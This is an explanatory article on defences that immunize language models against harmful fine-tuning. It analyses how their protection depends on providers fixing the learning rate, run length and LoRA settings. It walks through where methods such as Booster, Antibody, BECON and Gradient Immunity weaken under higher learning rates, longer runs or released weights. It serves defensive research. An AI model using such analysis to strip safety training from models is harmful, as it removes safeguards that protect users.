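# How far immunization against harmful fine-tuning depends on the provider fixing the training settings

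## Fine-tuning services, immunization and the settings of a training run

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples to teach it a task, a format or a tone. Companies sell it as a hosted service: a customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of its own model on them. Fine-tuning can also undo the model's safety training, because a few harmful examples may be enough to make the model answer requests it used to refuse. One proposed remedy is immunization, in which the provider trains the model in advance so that later fine-tuning on harmful data fails or at least becomes harder. Many published immunization experiments assume that the provider also picks the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the other settings of the run. Some services let the customer pick them, so it matters how much of the protection depends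 on the provider fixing these settings.

### Safety training and harmful fine-tuning

After pretraining, a language model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then add safety training, usually through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on harmful prompts paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer rewards the model for the kinds of answer that people prefer. Neither method removes what the model learned earlier. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) call safety training "a delicate veil" in their survey of the field, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*.

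Harmful fine-tuning is further training on data that teaches the model to comply with harmful requests. Some users do this on purpose, while others do it by accident because they never filter the examples they collect from their own business. In *Booster*, the paper that introduced the immunization method of that name, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama2-7B, a small open model from Meta, separately on harmful examples and on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Training on the harmful examples quickly made the model better at predicting harmful answers, including answers to questions that weren't in the training data. Training on SST2 barely changed its behaviour on harmful prompts. Other groups have found that harmless data can weaken refusals too, so the SST2 result does not hold for every task.

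### From upload to deployed model

Fine-tuning a model through a provider's service takes the customer only a few steps. In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer builds a dataset of prompts with the desired answers, uploads it, creates a fine-tuning job and evaluates the outcome. To create the job, the customer must specify only a base model, the uploaded file and a training method. OpenAI is now winding down this platform. Bolli (2026) describes a similar job on Microsoft's platform to train GPT-4.1 to summarize medical articles. The customer provides two data files, runs the job with the default settings and deploys the model to an endpoint that accepts prompts.

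The provider does the rest on its own machines. It has already safety-trained the base model once for all customers. For each job, it trains the model on the uploaded data and hosts the result, so the customer sees the tuned model's answers but has no access to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Providers seldom repeat the safety training after a customer's job. According to a survey by Huang and colleagues, repeating it for every request would cost too much and could spoil the customization the customer paid for.

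### The settings

Training changes the weights in small moves. For a given example, the loss is a number that is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability, and the gradient is the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. The simplest training rule goes the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the **learning rate**, which scales how far the weights move at each update, or **step**. The **batch size** is the number of examples whose gradients the trainer averages to make one step, and an **epoch** is one full pass through the training data.

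Suppose a customer uploads 1,000 examples and the run lasts 20 epochs with a batch size of 10. Each epoch takes 100 steps, so the run takes 2,000. These are the defaults in the Booster experiments, along with a learning rate of 1e-5. By default, one example in ten is harmful, so the model trains on 100 harmful examples 20 times each, an average of one per batch.

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) also used 1,000 examples, 20 epochs and a learning rate of 1e-5 for the same SST2 task. Its batch size was 5, which makes 4,000 steps. That is twice as many weight updates as in the first run, a difference that comparing only the data, epochs and learning rate would miss.

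Two more settings affect how far the weights move. The **schedule** varies the learning rate during the run. A schedule that falls linearly to zero halves the sum of the learning rates over all the steps, compared with keeping the rate constant. The **optimizer** is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a very common optimizer, rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step whether its gradient is large or small. The Booster and Vaccine runs both use AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

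### LoRA, and why 1e-5 is not always 1e-5

The same runs do not train the model's original weights at all. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, as does the hosted service in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it as a cheap substitute for full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which together form the adapter:

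W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

Training updates only B and A. The **rank** r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, so a higher rank makes the adapter larger. **Alpha** (α) is a constant, chosen in advance by whoever runs the training. B starts at zero, so the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the original.

The factor α/r scales the adapter's learned update when it is added to the model's weights, and it varies considerably between set-ups. In the Booster runs, α is 4 and r is 32, which gives a low factor of 1/8. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) describes the usual conventions as a fixed α of 32 or 64, or an α equal to r or 2r, which gives a factor of 1 or 2.

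If two rank-32 adapters start from the same values, one with α = 4 and the other with α = 32, and both are trained with Adam at a learning rate of 1e-5, the first step moves each entry of B by about 1e-5 in both. That change is then multiplied by α divided by the rank, which is 1/8 for the first adapter and 1 for the second, so the model's effective weights shift eight times as far with the larger α. The Booster set-up, with α = 4, would need a learning rate of 8e-5 to start at the same pace. Under the simple rule given earlier, the gap would be 64-fold, because the factor also enters the gradient of B. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the general rule that under Adam the size of the first updates depends on the product of α, the initial scale of A and the learning rate of B.

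Comparing α/r between adapters of different rank is misleading, because BA is a sum of r terms and a higher rank adds terms as fast as the factor shrinks them. Ranks vary widely. Vaccine used 8, while Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) used 256 in *Antidote*, a method for repairing a model after fine-tuning. With α held at 32, Thinking Machines found almost identical learning curves early in training at different ranks, and the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. Rank matters more over longer runs. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) attributes slow learning at high rank to the α/r factor, and *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the best learning rate can change with rank.

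Converting α into learning rate also has limits. Hu and colleagues considered the two roughly equivalent under Adam, provided that the initialization scales to match. Raising α eightfold and cutting the learning rate eightfold leaves the first step unchanged, but A then moves away from its starting values more slowly, and the run increasingly differs from the original. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports that a well-chosen scaling factor lets the adapter fit its data more closely than changing the learning rate alone does. So the eightfold figure holds at the start of training but is only a rough guide by the end.

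The best learning rate also depends on whether a run uses LoRA or full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for training all the weights, so a value of 1e-5 may be ordinary for full fine-tuning but low for LoRA.

### Four ways to immunize a model

Immunization has a fairly exact meaning in this literature. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for it, of which the main one is resistance. The defender sets a threshold of harmfulness, and the attacker should need as many training steps as possible to push the model past it, ideally more than the attacker has the resources to run. The model must also keep its ordinary abilities, withstand harmful examples that the defender did not have, and remain trainable on harmless tasks. Because resistance is defined by the number of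 steps an attack needs, a defence can succeed under this definition even if a long enough attack would break it.

Four methods recur in the evidence.

Harmful fine-tuning moves a model's hidden embeddings, the vectors its layers pass to one another, away from where safety training left them. Vaccine addresses this drift during safety training. The provider computes the small shift in the embeddings that would most damage the model's safe answers, then trains the weights to give those answers despite the shift.

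**RepNoise** (representation noising) tries to remove the information in a model that an attacker could use to restore harmful behaviour through fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues train the model to predict harmful answers badly and harmless ones well, while pushing its internal activations on harmful text towards random noise.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) describe **TAR** (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The method repeatedly simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how safe the attacked model is, and adjusts the original weights so that the model is safer after the next simulated attack. A second term in the training objective preserves general ability.

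With **Booster**, the provider computes how much a single small training step on harmful data would reduce the model's loss on harmful answers, and trains the model to keep that reduction small. The provider continues ordinary refusal training at the same time.

All four methods appeal to a fine-tuning service because the provider does the extra computation only once. In the Booster experiments by Huang and colleagues, the safety-training stage took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 hours for plain supervised safety training. Each customer's job afterwards took 0.10 hours in both cases.

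### Measuring protection

The **harmful ratio**, written p, is the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. The **harmful score** is the percentage of the tuned model's answers to harmful prompts that a moderation model flags as harmful, so lower is safer. **Fine-tuning accuracy** is the tuned model's accuracy on the customer's own task. Both measures are needed because a provider could keep any model safe by training it so little that it learned nothing.

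In the default Booster experiment, harmful examples make up a fraction p = 0.1 of the fine-tuning data. Huang and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model on 1,000 unseen prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers. The harmful score, the percentage of responses classified as unsafe, was 33.7 for a model with plain safety training and 8.3 for the Booster model. Both had about 93% accuracy on SST2. When p rose to 0.2 with the training settings unchanged, Booster's harmful score rose to 25.5, compared with 61.7 for plain safety training.

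Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, even when they have the same name. After fine-tuning on entirely clean SST2 data, Llama2-7B with plain safety training had a harmful score of 1.3 in the Booster experiments and 48.6 in the Vaccine experiments. The safety training differed between the two, so the gap need not come from batch size or rank. Rosati and colleagues instead report an average classifier score between 0 and 1, and Tamirisa and colleagues rely partly on multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security. Comparisons are safest within one paper, between models that went through the same run.

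### Three levels of attacker control

The value of a result depends on what the attacker could change in the experiment, and there are three cases to distinguish.

With **data only**, the attacker writes the training examples and the provider decides everything else. This is the standard model of a fine-tuning service in the research. Huang and colleagues state in their survey that users have no control over the training process or its settings, and *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) still gives the provider full control of the fine-tuning. The attacker can raise the harmful ratio or upload more examples. If the batch size and the number of epochs stay fixed, more examples also mean more steps, so the attacker has some indirect influence on the length of the run.

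With **data and settings**, the attacker also chooses some of the numbers that govern training. OpenAI, for example, lists batch size, a learning rate multiplier and the number of epochs as optional inputs to a fine-tuning job. The run still takes place on the provider's machines, so the provider can limit the values it accepts, inspect the data, test the tuned model before release and filter its answers afterwards.

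In the open-weight setting, the attacker has **the weights themselves**, because the developer published them or someone stole them. The attacker can pick any optimizer, any schedule and any number of steps, train all the weights instead of an adapter, and start again whenever a run fails. The defender cannot intervene after release. RepNoise and TAR are both designed for this setting, where the only limit is the attack budget, meaning the data, steps and computing the attacker is willing to use. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable limit, which is a quarter of the steps in Booster's default run.

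## The assumption that the provider fixes the settings, and which results rest on it

In the standard experiment for a fine-tuning service, the attacker chooses the training examples and nothing else. The researchers choose the learning rate, the number of epochs and the adapter, and then mix harmful examples into an ordinary customer's data. A low harmful score at the end means that the model withstood that data under those settings. To conclude that a real service is safe from the same attack, one has to add five premises:

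1. The provider runs the training.
2. The provider also chooses the training settings.
3. The values it chooses lie where researchers measured the defence.
4. Those values are good enough for the tasks customers bring.
5. The model's weights never leave the provider.

If the first three hold, the measured result applies to the service. The fixed settings must also produce models good enough for customers' tasks, or the provider will come under pressure to change the settings or let customers change them. Keeping the weights in-house prevents anyone from training the model further elsewhere.

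### How the premises come apart

A hosted service can satisfy one of these premises and break another. For example, a provider might run every job on its own machines but let customers choose the learning rate. Even if its immunized model did well in tests at a learning rate of 1e-5 for 20 epochs, a customer could enter 1e-4, which is ten times the tested rate.

A stricter competitor doesn't let customers set the learning rate. Its engineers use 2e-4 for every job because adapters learn faster at that rate. The provider therefore fixes the settings, but its learning rate is twenty times the one used in the tests.

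Another company copies the tested training settings exactly. Customers who want a model to sort film reviews are satisfied, but a law firm that wants drafts in its house style finds the tuned model almost unchanged and asks for longer training. Researchers measured the defence at the original settings, which don't change the model enough for this firm.

Suppose that every customer's task does well on the tested recipe, and the provider lets customers download the finished model. Anyone who downloads it can continue training it on their own, with any settings.

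A customer can also run the training without seeing the weights. A provider could keep the model on its own machines and let the customer direct each update from a script over the network. The customer would then control the learning rate, the number of steps and the training code.

### The case for the assumption

A provider chooses which training settings to expose, and a request for a learning rate that the interface does not accept fails. Such a limit can be a legitimate part of a defence. A bank card's four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, but it protects the account because the cash machine allows just a few tries. A provider could likewise fix the learning rate, immunize the model for that rate and test exactly the combination it sells. If the fixed rate is 1e-5, an experiment at that rate tests the product, while a failure at 1e-3 does not apply to it because customers cannot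 select that rate.

This argument makes a fixed-settings experiment a legitimate test of a fixed-settings service. But it establishes only that operators can fix the settings, and OpenAI, for one, lets customers choose several of them. The PIN comparison also shows that the claim covers the model and the limit together. If another service runs the same immunized weights under different limits, the old measurement does not describe what its customers can do.

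Even a strict operator may give the user some control over the length of the run, because a larger upload means more steps. In the Antibody paper, Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of training examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, while holding the harmful ratio at 20%. Larger uploads improved accuracy on the task and raised the harmful score. They also contained more distinct harmful examples, so the extra steps may not be the only cause of the higher harmful score. Either way, an operator who wants to control the length of the run has to cap the upload size or the total number of steps.

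### Defences that need the provider's own training code

Antibody's threat model states the assumption outright: the provider has "full control over the fine-tuning process". The method uses that control for more than the settings. The provider first gives the model safety training that leaves it with very small gradients on harmful examples. It then replaces ordinary fine-tuning with a weighted version, in which it scores each example in a batch by comparing the uploaded answer with a stock refusal:

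r = log [ P(uploaded answer | prompt) / P(refusal | prompt) ]

A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and each example contributes to the update in proportion to its weight. A safety-trained model gives a refusal a higher probability than a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores and hardly change the model's parameters.

Nguyen and colleagues measured what each part adds, using GSM8K data with a harmful ratio of 0.2. Plain safety training ended with a harmful score of 23.9. The gradient-shrinking step lowered it to 13.0, the weighted fine-tuning to 4.4, and a further term in the safety training to 1.2. Much of the protection therefore exists only while the provider runs its own code. A customer who wrote the training loop could leave out the weighting, but one who could change only the learning rate could not.

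The paper also acknowledges that immunization applied entirely before fine-tuning may fail under many training steps or large learning rates, and it includes some runs at other values. In its threat model, the provider releases the tuned model to the user, but the paper doesn't specify whether the user gets an endpoint or a copy of the weights. If the user gets a copy, the weighting protects only the first round of training.

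Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, also place their defence inside the training loop. They limit the share of safety examples on which the model may get worse by more than a set amount. At each step the provider leaves the customer's update alone if it respects that limit, and otherwise makes the smallest correction that restores it. In symbols, g is the estimated excess over the limit, d is the direction of the update, and the correction enforces

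∇g · d ≤ −κg

where κ sets how firmly the method pushes back. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1/η, the inverse of the learning rate. A step of size η then changes g by about η∇g · d, which is at most −g, so to a first approximation one step removes the whole excess. The provider has to know the learning rate to do this, but the formula does not require the rate to be 1e-5. The approximation does get worse as the steps get larger.

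Running the training does not always let a provider prevent harmful fine-tuning, as a comparison in the RepNoise paper shows. Rosati and colleagues tested Security Vectors, a defence in which the defender trains an adapter on harmful data and keeps it frozen in the model during the attacker's fine-tuning. Only the party that runs the training can ensure that the adapter stays in place. With 1,000 harmful examples, the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07 at a learning rate of 3e-5 and 0.52 at 8e-5. The defender controlled the process in both runs, but raising the learning rate less than threefold removed most of the benefit.

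### Broader threat models and narrower tests

Other work drops the assumption that the provider fixes the settings from its threat model but keeps it in some of its experiments. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) write in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that immunization must work where "an attacker can control the fine-tuning hyperparameters". Their method, BECON, trains the model so that harmful examples produce small gradients and the loss on them curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, which tends to slow gradient descent.

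BECON was evaluated as a service defence and as an open-weight defence. In the service experiment, the provider controls the fine-tuning, and every job on a given model uses the same recipe. With Llama-2-7B, GSM8K data and a harmful ratio of 0.2, BECON had a harmful score of 3.7, compared with 9.1 for Booster and 23.9 for plain safety training. These results depend on fixed settings, as Booster's original results do, regardless of what the BECON paper's introduction says about attackers.

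The open-weight experiment varies the settings, with six learning rates from 5e-6 to 1e-3 and six run lengths from 5 to 100 epochs. Every method has the same score at 5 epochs in the run-length sweep as at 1e-5 in the learning-rate sweep, which indicates that the sweeps share that run. So Nguyen and colleagues varied the run length only at 1e-5 and the learning rate only at 5 epochs. This covers 11 of the 36 possible combinations, and none of them pairs a higher rate with a longer run. The omission matters little at the extremes, where BECON's protection had already faded in each sweep separately, but it matters more for moderate settings, such as 5e-5 for 20 epochs, which a customer who controls both settings could easily choose.

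Another test covers a smaller range of settings. The attacker trains all the weights instead of an adapter, using 100 harmful examples, learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-5, and one to five epochs.

RepNoise and TAR never relied on a provider during fine-tuning. To test RepNoise against attacks that train a model to answer harmful questions, Rosati and colleagues used learning rates of 3e-5, 6e-5 and 8e-5, with either 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples. For attacks that train it to produce toxic text, they used 351 examples and four epochs throughout, and varied only the learning rate. The highest rate in these tests is less than three times the lowest, which is a small range given that an attacker can choose any rate.

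When Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, they faulted defences from around the same time, including RepNoise, for being tested against few attacks or for having limited robustness. They ran up to 26 attacks, varying the learning rate, its schedule, the optimizer and the batch size, and added new attacks when they found ones that broke intermediate versions of TAR. However, their main comparison averages over the attacks, while a real attacker would keep the most successful attempt.

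Open-weight tests are useful to a service that lets customers choose training settings, because those customers can do less than someone who holds the weights. If a model withstands harmful fine-tuning across a range of learning rates and run lengths in an open-weight test, it should also withstand it on a service that limits customers to that range, provided the data and the type of fine-tuning are comparable. The tests don't show whether the model would withstand settings outside that range.

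### A gate that stays with the provider

The gap between the attacker described and the attacks performed is widest in work on a partly protected release. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider that publishes most of a model's weights but protects a small component, for instance by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computations. The attacker fully controls training on the exposed weights, including the data, the optimizer and the training code. The threat model excludes removing, bypassing or replacing the protected component.

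That component contains a gate, placed after the model's last layer, which the provider calibrates on harmful text. When an example's activations fall inside the calibrated region, the gate sets the gradient to zero, so the layers below learn nothing from it. The gate barely changes an ordinary forward pass, so the model answers as before.

Huang and colleagues tested the harmful attack at one learning rate, 4e-5. They trained the last five layers on roughly 100 harmful examples, but the paper does not give the number of epochs or the batch size. The attack did not change the share of harmful prompts that succeeded in any of the six combinations of model and dataset.

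Using a single learning rate is less of a weakness when the gate catches every example, because the learning rate then multiplies a gradient of zero. But the test was set up so that the gate would catch everything. For two of the three datasets, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that the defender had used to build the gate, and the threshold was high enough to block all of them. An attacker who uses different examples may get some past the gate, and then the size of the updates matters.

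In a separate experiment with one model, Huang and colleagues continued training on harmless data unlike the data used for calibration, at three learning rates. Afterwards, the gate still blocked every harmful reference example at 1e-5 and 4e-5, but none at 3e-4. This shows that the gate's calibration can depend on the learning rate, which the threat model lets the attacker choose. It does not establish the learning rate at which a harmful attack would succeed, because the training data was harmless. The main result does not require the provider to fix the learning rate, but it does require the attacker's examples to resemble the defender's and the protected component to stay in place.

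### The recipe that recurs

The service experiments share some training settings as well as a threat model. The table gives the default settings for five of them, with the number of updates calculated from the other columns.

| Work | Learning rate | Epochs | Examples | Batch size | Updates | LoRA | Harmful ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine (2024) | 1e-5 | 20 | 1,000 | 5 | 4,000 | rank 8 | varied |
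| Booster (2024) | 1e-5 | 20 | 1,000 | 10 | 2,000 | rank 32, alpha 4 | 0.1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Antibody (2026) | 1e-5 | 20 | 1,000 | 16 | about 1,250 | rank 32, alpha 4 | 0.2 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) | 1e-5 | 20 | 1,000 | 10 | 2,000 | rank 32, alpha 4 | 0.5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, BECON service test (2026) | 1e-5 | 20 | 1,000 | 16 | about 1,250 | rank 32, alpha 4 | 0.2 |

All five papers in the table use a learning rate of 1e-5 and 20 epochs. The other three works compared here, RepNoise, TAR and *Gradient Immunity*, deal with weights that the provider has released in whole or in part. These eight papers do not cover the whole field, and the recipe shared by the five does not reflect five independent choices. One group wrote both Vaccine and Booster, Antibody and BECON share several authors, and Entesari and Fazlyab took the method-specific settings of earlier defences from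 the original papers wherever they could. Reusing the recipe makes new methods easier to compare with old ones, but it is not evidence that commercial services train this way.

In the Antibody, BECON and *Beyond Average Safety* experiments, the same researchers train the model for safety at a learning rate of 5e-4 but simulate the customer's fine-tuning at 1e-5, which is 50 times lower, with the same adapter rank and alpha. These models can therefore train usefully at rates far above the one the customer gets, although this does not prove that customers need 5e-4, because safety training has a different purpose.

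Whether a learning rate of 1e-5 for 20 epochs is enough depends on the task. It is enough for SST2, where Llama-2-7B reaches about 93%. For AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Nguyen and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on 700 examples, or roughly 4,400 updates. Booster's advantage over plain safety training was then under three points (36.9 against 39.5), but the task had changed as well as the length of the run, so the longer run may not explain the small gap.

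GSM8K is a more awkward example. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, Qwen-3.5-9B solved 38% of the test problems before any safety training and 25% after it. Fine-tuning on data that was half GSM8K and half harmful examples raised the average to only 30%. That figure is imprecise, because the test had 200 problems and the result varied by about eight points between runs. Still, a customer who paid for this fine-tuning would have reason to ask for other settings, even if cleaner data might have been a better remedy.

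Using the same training settings does not guarantee the published protection either. With Llama-2-7B, SST2 data and a harmful ratio of 0.2, Nguyen and colleagues measured a harmful score of 14.3 for Booster and 36.3 for plain safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab kept the learning rate, the epochs, the number of examples and the adapter's rank and alpha, but used the newer Qwen-3.5-4B. Booster then did worse than plain safety training, scoring 66.5 against 54.6 at a harmful ratio of 0.5 and 46.4 against 42.5 at a ratio of 0.05.

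Booster may have done worse because the model changed, but the safety data also differed, and Booster had 20 epochs of safety training while the plain baseline had 3, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. It still shows that a provider could match every setting in the table and be outside the conditions in which Booster worked. The provider would therefore have to repeat the test with its own model and safety data.

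## Why protection depends on the learning rate and the number of steps

Harmful fine-tuning lowers a model's harmful loss, which is its loss on answers that comply with harmful requests. Immunization cannot block the updates in a run, but the provider can choose starting weights from which each update lowers the harmful loss only a little, or from which the weights must move far to lower it enough for the attacker. Both kinds of protection weaken as the weights move away from their starting point, and the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far the weights move.

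### Crossing a flat region

Under the simple training rule, each step moves the weights by η times the gradient. If G is the length of the harmful gradient, the step covers a distance of ηG. As long as the step is small, the harmful loss falls by about

ηG × G = ηG²

G appears twice because it measures the steepness of the slope and also scales the length of the step. If a provider makes the harmful gradient ten times smaller, the loss falls a hundred times less per step. An attacker who then raises the learning rate tenfold recovers only a factor of ten.

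The attacker does better when the flatness ends after a certain distance. Suppose that G is at most 1 everywhere within a distance R = 0.1 of the released weights. (BECON's training simulates harmful steps of length 0.1, but the value of G is just a round number.) No step can cover more than ηG, so leaving this flat region takes at least

R / (ηG) steps

This comes to 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 1e-5 and 1,000 steps at 1e-4. Booster's default run of 2,000 steps would cover at most a fifth of the distance at 1e-5, but at 1e-4 it could leave the region halfway through. An attacker who had to keep 1e-5 could still leave the region by training for 100 epochs instead of 20. Without the flattening, if G were 10, the run could cover the same distance in 1,000 steps at 1e-5, so raising the learning rate tenfold cancels the entire delay that flattening adds.

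At either learning rate, crossing the region lowers the harmful loss by at most RG, or 0.1. Faster training gets the attacker to the edge sooner, and how much the loss falls after that depends on the slope outside the region. If G is 10 there, each step lowers the harmful loss 100 times as much as a step inside.

This arithmetic assumes an idealized landscape, which real models match only in part. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tracked the gradients while attacking models with earlier defences. The gradients were often larger than usual at the start. In runs where RepNoise and two unlearning methods resisted the attack, the gradients later became small and the loss stopped changing. So some defended models have a plateau, but the attacker does not always start on it.

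### The finite attacker built into each defence

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences and sorts their training objectives into four templates. All four start from an alignment loss, which rewards refusals on harmful prompts and good answers on ordinary ones. The templates differ in how they represent the future attacker.

The first template uses a **bounded perturbation**. The provider minimizes the worst alignment loss over a set Δ of small changes:

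max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ)

Here θ stands for the weights, although some methods apply the change δ to the activations instead. Vaccine, for example, perturbs the hidden embeddings. The model should keep refusing as long as fine-tuning causes changes no larger than those in Δ, but a higher learning rate or a longer run can cause larger changes.

RepNoise follows the second template, **scrambled representations**. It pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards noise, so an attacker's gradient at the released weights should carry little usable signal. But the provider scrambled only the representations that existed before release, and later training can build new ones.

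In the third template, a **simulated attack**, the provider computes the weights θ′ that a short attack would produce and penalizes something about them:

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

Booster simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalizes the fall in loss on harmful data. TAR simulates 64 steps and rewards safety at the end. CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, but it aims to make a real attack ruin the model. It trains the model so that, after the simulated step, it would output a fixed error token on ordinary dialogue.

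TAR's development shows how closely a defence can fit the attack that the provider simulates. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried maximizing the simulated attacker's loss. The model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps of the attack, but the loss stayed low at later steps. They had more success rewarding the attacked model for spreading its probability evenly over possible next words. This eventually held the simulated attacker back throughout the attack.

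The last template is a **trained link** between harmful learning and loss of ability. A small harmful step changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about

−η × (∇L_ordinary · ∇L_harmful)

A small step of harmful fine-tuning increases the model's loss on ordinary tasks if the harmful and ordinary gradients point in opposing directions, and a method called SEAM trains the model so that they do. SDD, a related method, trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that unlearning this habit should also damage its ability to follow instructions. For small steps, the learning rate scales the harmful gain and the lost ability equally, so changing it does not reduce the ability lost for a given harmful gain. That loss can shrink once the weights have moved to a place where the gradients no longer oppose each other.

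Zloczower and colleagues argue that nothing enforces these protections after release, and all 72 of their attacks on defended models left the model more harmful than before. However, the template does not determine exactly when protection ends. TAR's developers reported resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps, well beyond the 64 they simulated. Not every defence relies on a plateau, either, and Zloczower and colleagues present it as only one possible mechanism.

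### Flatness and curvature in BECON

Flatness alone is a weak defense because it lets the attacker take larger steps. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If the harmful loss were a bowl with the same gentle curvature σ in every direction, an attacker could set the learning rate η to 1/σ and reach the bottom in a single step. To rule out that rate, the loss must curve much more sharply in some other direction.

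Along a direction with curvature σ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ησ. When η exceeds 2/σ, this factor drops below −1, and the weights jump across the valley and land further away every time. The sharpest direction therefore sets the limit for the whole run:

η < 2/σmax

The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, κ = σmax/σmin, is the condition number. When κ is large, a learning rate low enough for the sharp directions makes slow progress along the flat ones. BECON's objective combines this effect with small gradients:

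L_align + λ₁L_plateau + λ₂L_min − λ₃L_max

To compute the plateau term, the provider takes a step of length ρ against the harmful gradient and penalizes the resulting fall in harmful loss. For small ρ the fall is about ρG, so the penalty makes the gradient smaller. BECON gives more weight to the harmful examples whose loss changes most. Booster penalizes almost the same fall in harmful loss. Antibody's safety-training stage also takes one such step to find a flat region, and Nguyen and colleagues note that their update becomes Booster's if the weight on the flatness term stays constant.

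The other two terms deal with the condition number. Computing a language model's curvature in every direction would take far too much computation, so the provider splits each harmful batch into small groups and uses each group's squared gradient length to approximate it. L_min pushes the smallest of these values down, and L_max pushes the largest up. L_max works against the plateau term because it lengthens a harmful gradient that the plateau term is meant to shorten. In the main experiments, λ₁ is 5 and the other two weights are 0.1, but the terms have different scales, so these weights do not show their relative influence.

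Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the stand-in affects the real curvature by measuring that curvature during immunization in one adapter module of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The largest curvature rose and the smallest fell, as they intended. They did not repeat this check on the larger models used for their main results.

### BECON's theorem, term by term

The BECON paper's main theorem concerns the gap between the current harmful loss and the lowest value that training could reach. An attacker wants to close the gap, so a lower bound on it is a guarantee for the defender. When κ is above 2 and the learning rate lies between 1/(κσmax) and 2/σmax, the bound after T steps is

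gap ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3T) × initial gap − (η − 1/(κσmax)) × (1 − 1/κ²) × S

S is a weighted sum of the squared gradient lengths along the run:

S = Σ (1 − 1/κ)^(3(T−1−i)) × Gᵢ², for i from 0 to T − 1

(The printed theorem starts this sum at i = 1, but the recursion in its proof gives i = 0. The difference matters because G₀ is the gradient at the released weights, which the provider can influence most directly.)

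Suppose the initial gap is 2, the largest curvature, σmax, is 1,000 and the smallest is 0.01. Then κ is 100,000, and gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/1,000, or 0.002. Both 1e-5 and 1e-4 are well below that limit. The provider would have to raise σmax above 20,000 to make 1e-4 unstable.

The first term shrinks with every step. After 2,000 steps it retains about 94% of the initial gap, or 1.88. If κ were 1,000, it would retain only 0.25%. The condition number therefore protects the model only if it is large compared with the number of steps, and any fixed value loses its effect in a long enough run.

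The second term subtracts roughly the learning rate times the sum of the squared gradient lengths. If every gradient in the run has length 1, it subtracts about 0.02 at a learning rate of 1e-5 and 0.19 at 1e-4, which leaves guaranteed gaps of 1.86 and 1.69. If the gradients have length 10, it subtracts 1.94 even at 1e-5. The bound then falls below zero and guarantees nothing, because the gap cannot be negative. This is the formal reason for the plateau term, since even a condition number of 100,000 does not guarantee protection when the gradients are large.

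Earlier work on condition numbers relied on an upper bound instead. At η = 1/σmax, BECON's own upper bound takes a similar form:

gap ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^T × initial gap

With κ = 100,000, the right-hand side falls by only a thousandth of a percent per step. It is tempting to conclude that training must be slow. But an upper bound is a promise to the person training that the gap will be no larger than this, and it may be much smaller. Consider a loss with just two directions:

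L(x, y) = ½(1,000x² + 0.01y²)

This example has a condition number of 100,000. If the model starts with an error in x and none in y, one step at η = 0.001 takes x to zero and finishes the training. The upper bound still holds, because it allows slow convergence but doesn't guarantee it. For an initial gap of 2, the starting gradient has length 63, and a plateau term is meant to prevent slopes this steep.

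A short gradient might also seem to be bad news, since gradients vanish at a minimum and the model could already have learned the harmful task. Nguyen and colleagues answer this with two inequalities:

G²/(2σmax) ≤ gap ≤ G²/(2σmin)

With the curvatures above and G = 1, the gap could be anything from 0.0005 to 50, so the gradient alone does not determine it. The continued refusal training does more to keep the model away from the harmful minimum, and the BECON model had a harmful score of only 0.67 before any attack.

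The theorem relies on two strong assumptions. It assumes that every step of gradient descent uses the entire dataset, whereas real runs use small batches, a case Nguyen and colleagues leave to future work. It also assumes that the loss has positive curvature in every direction at every point, so that it forms a single bowl, but a language model's loss does not have this shape.

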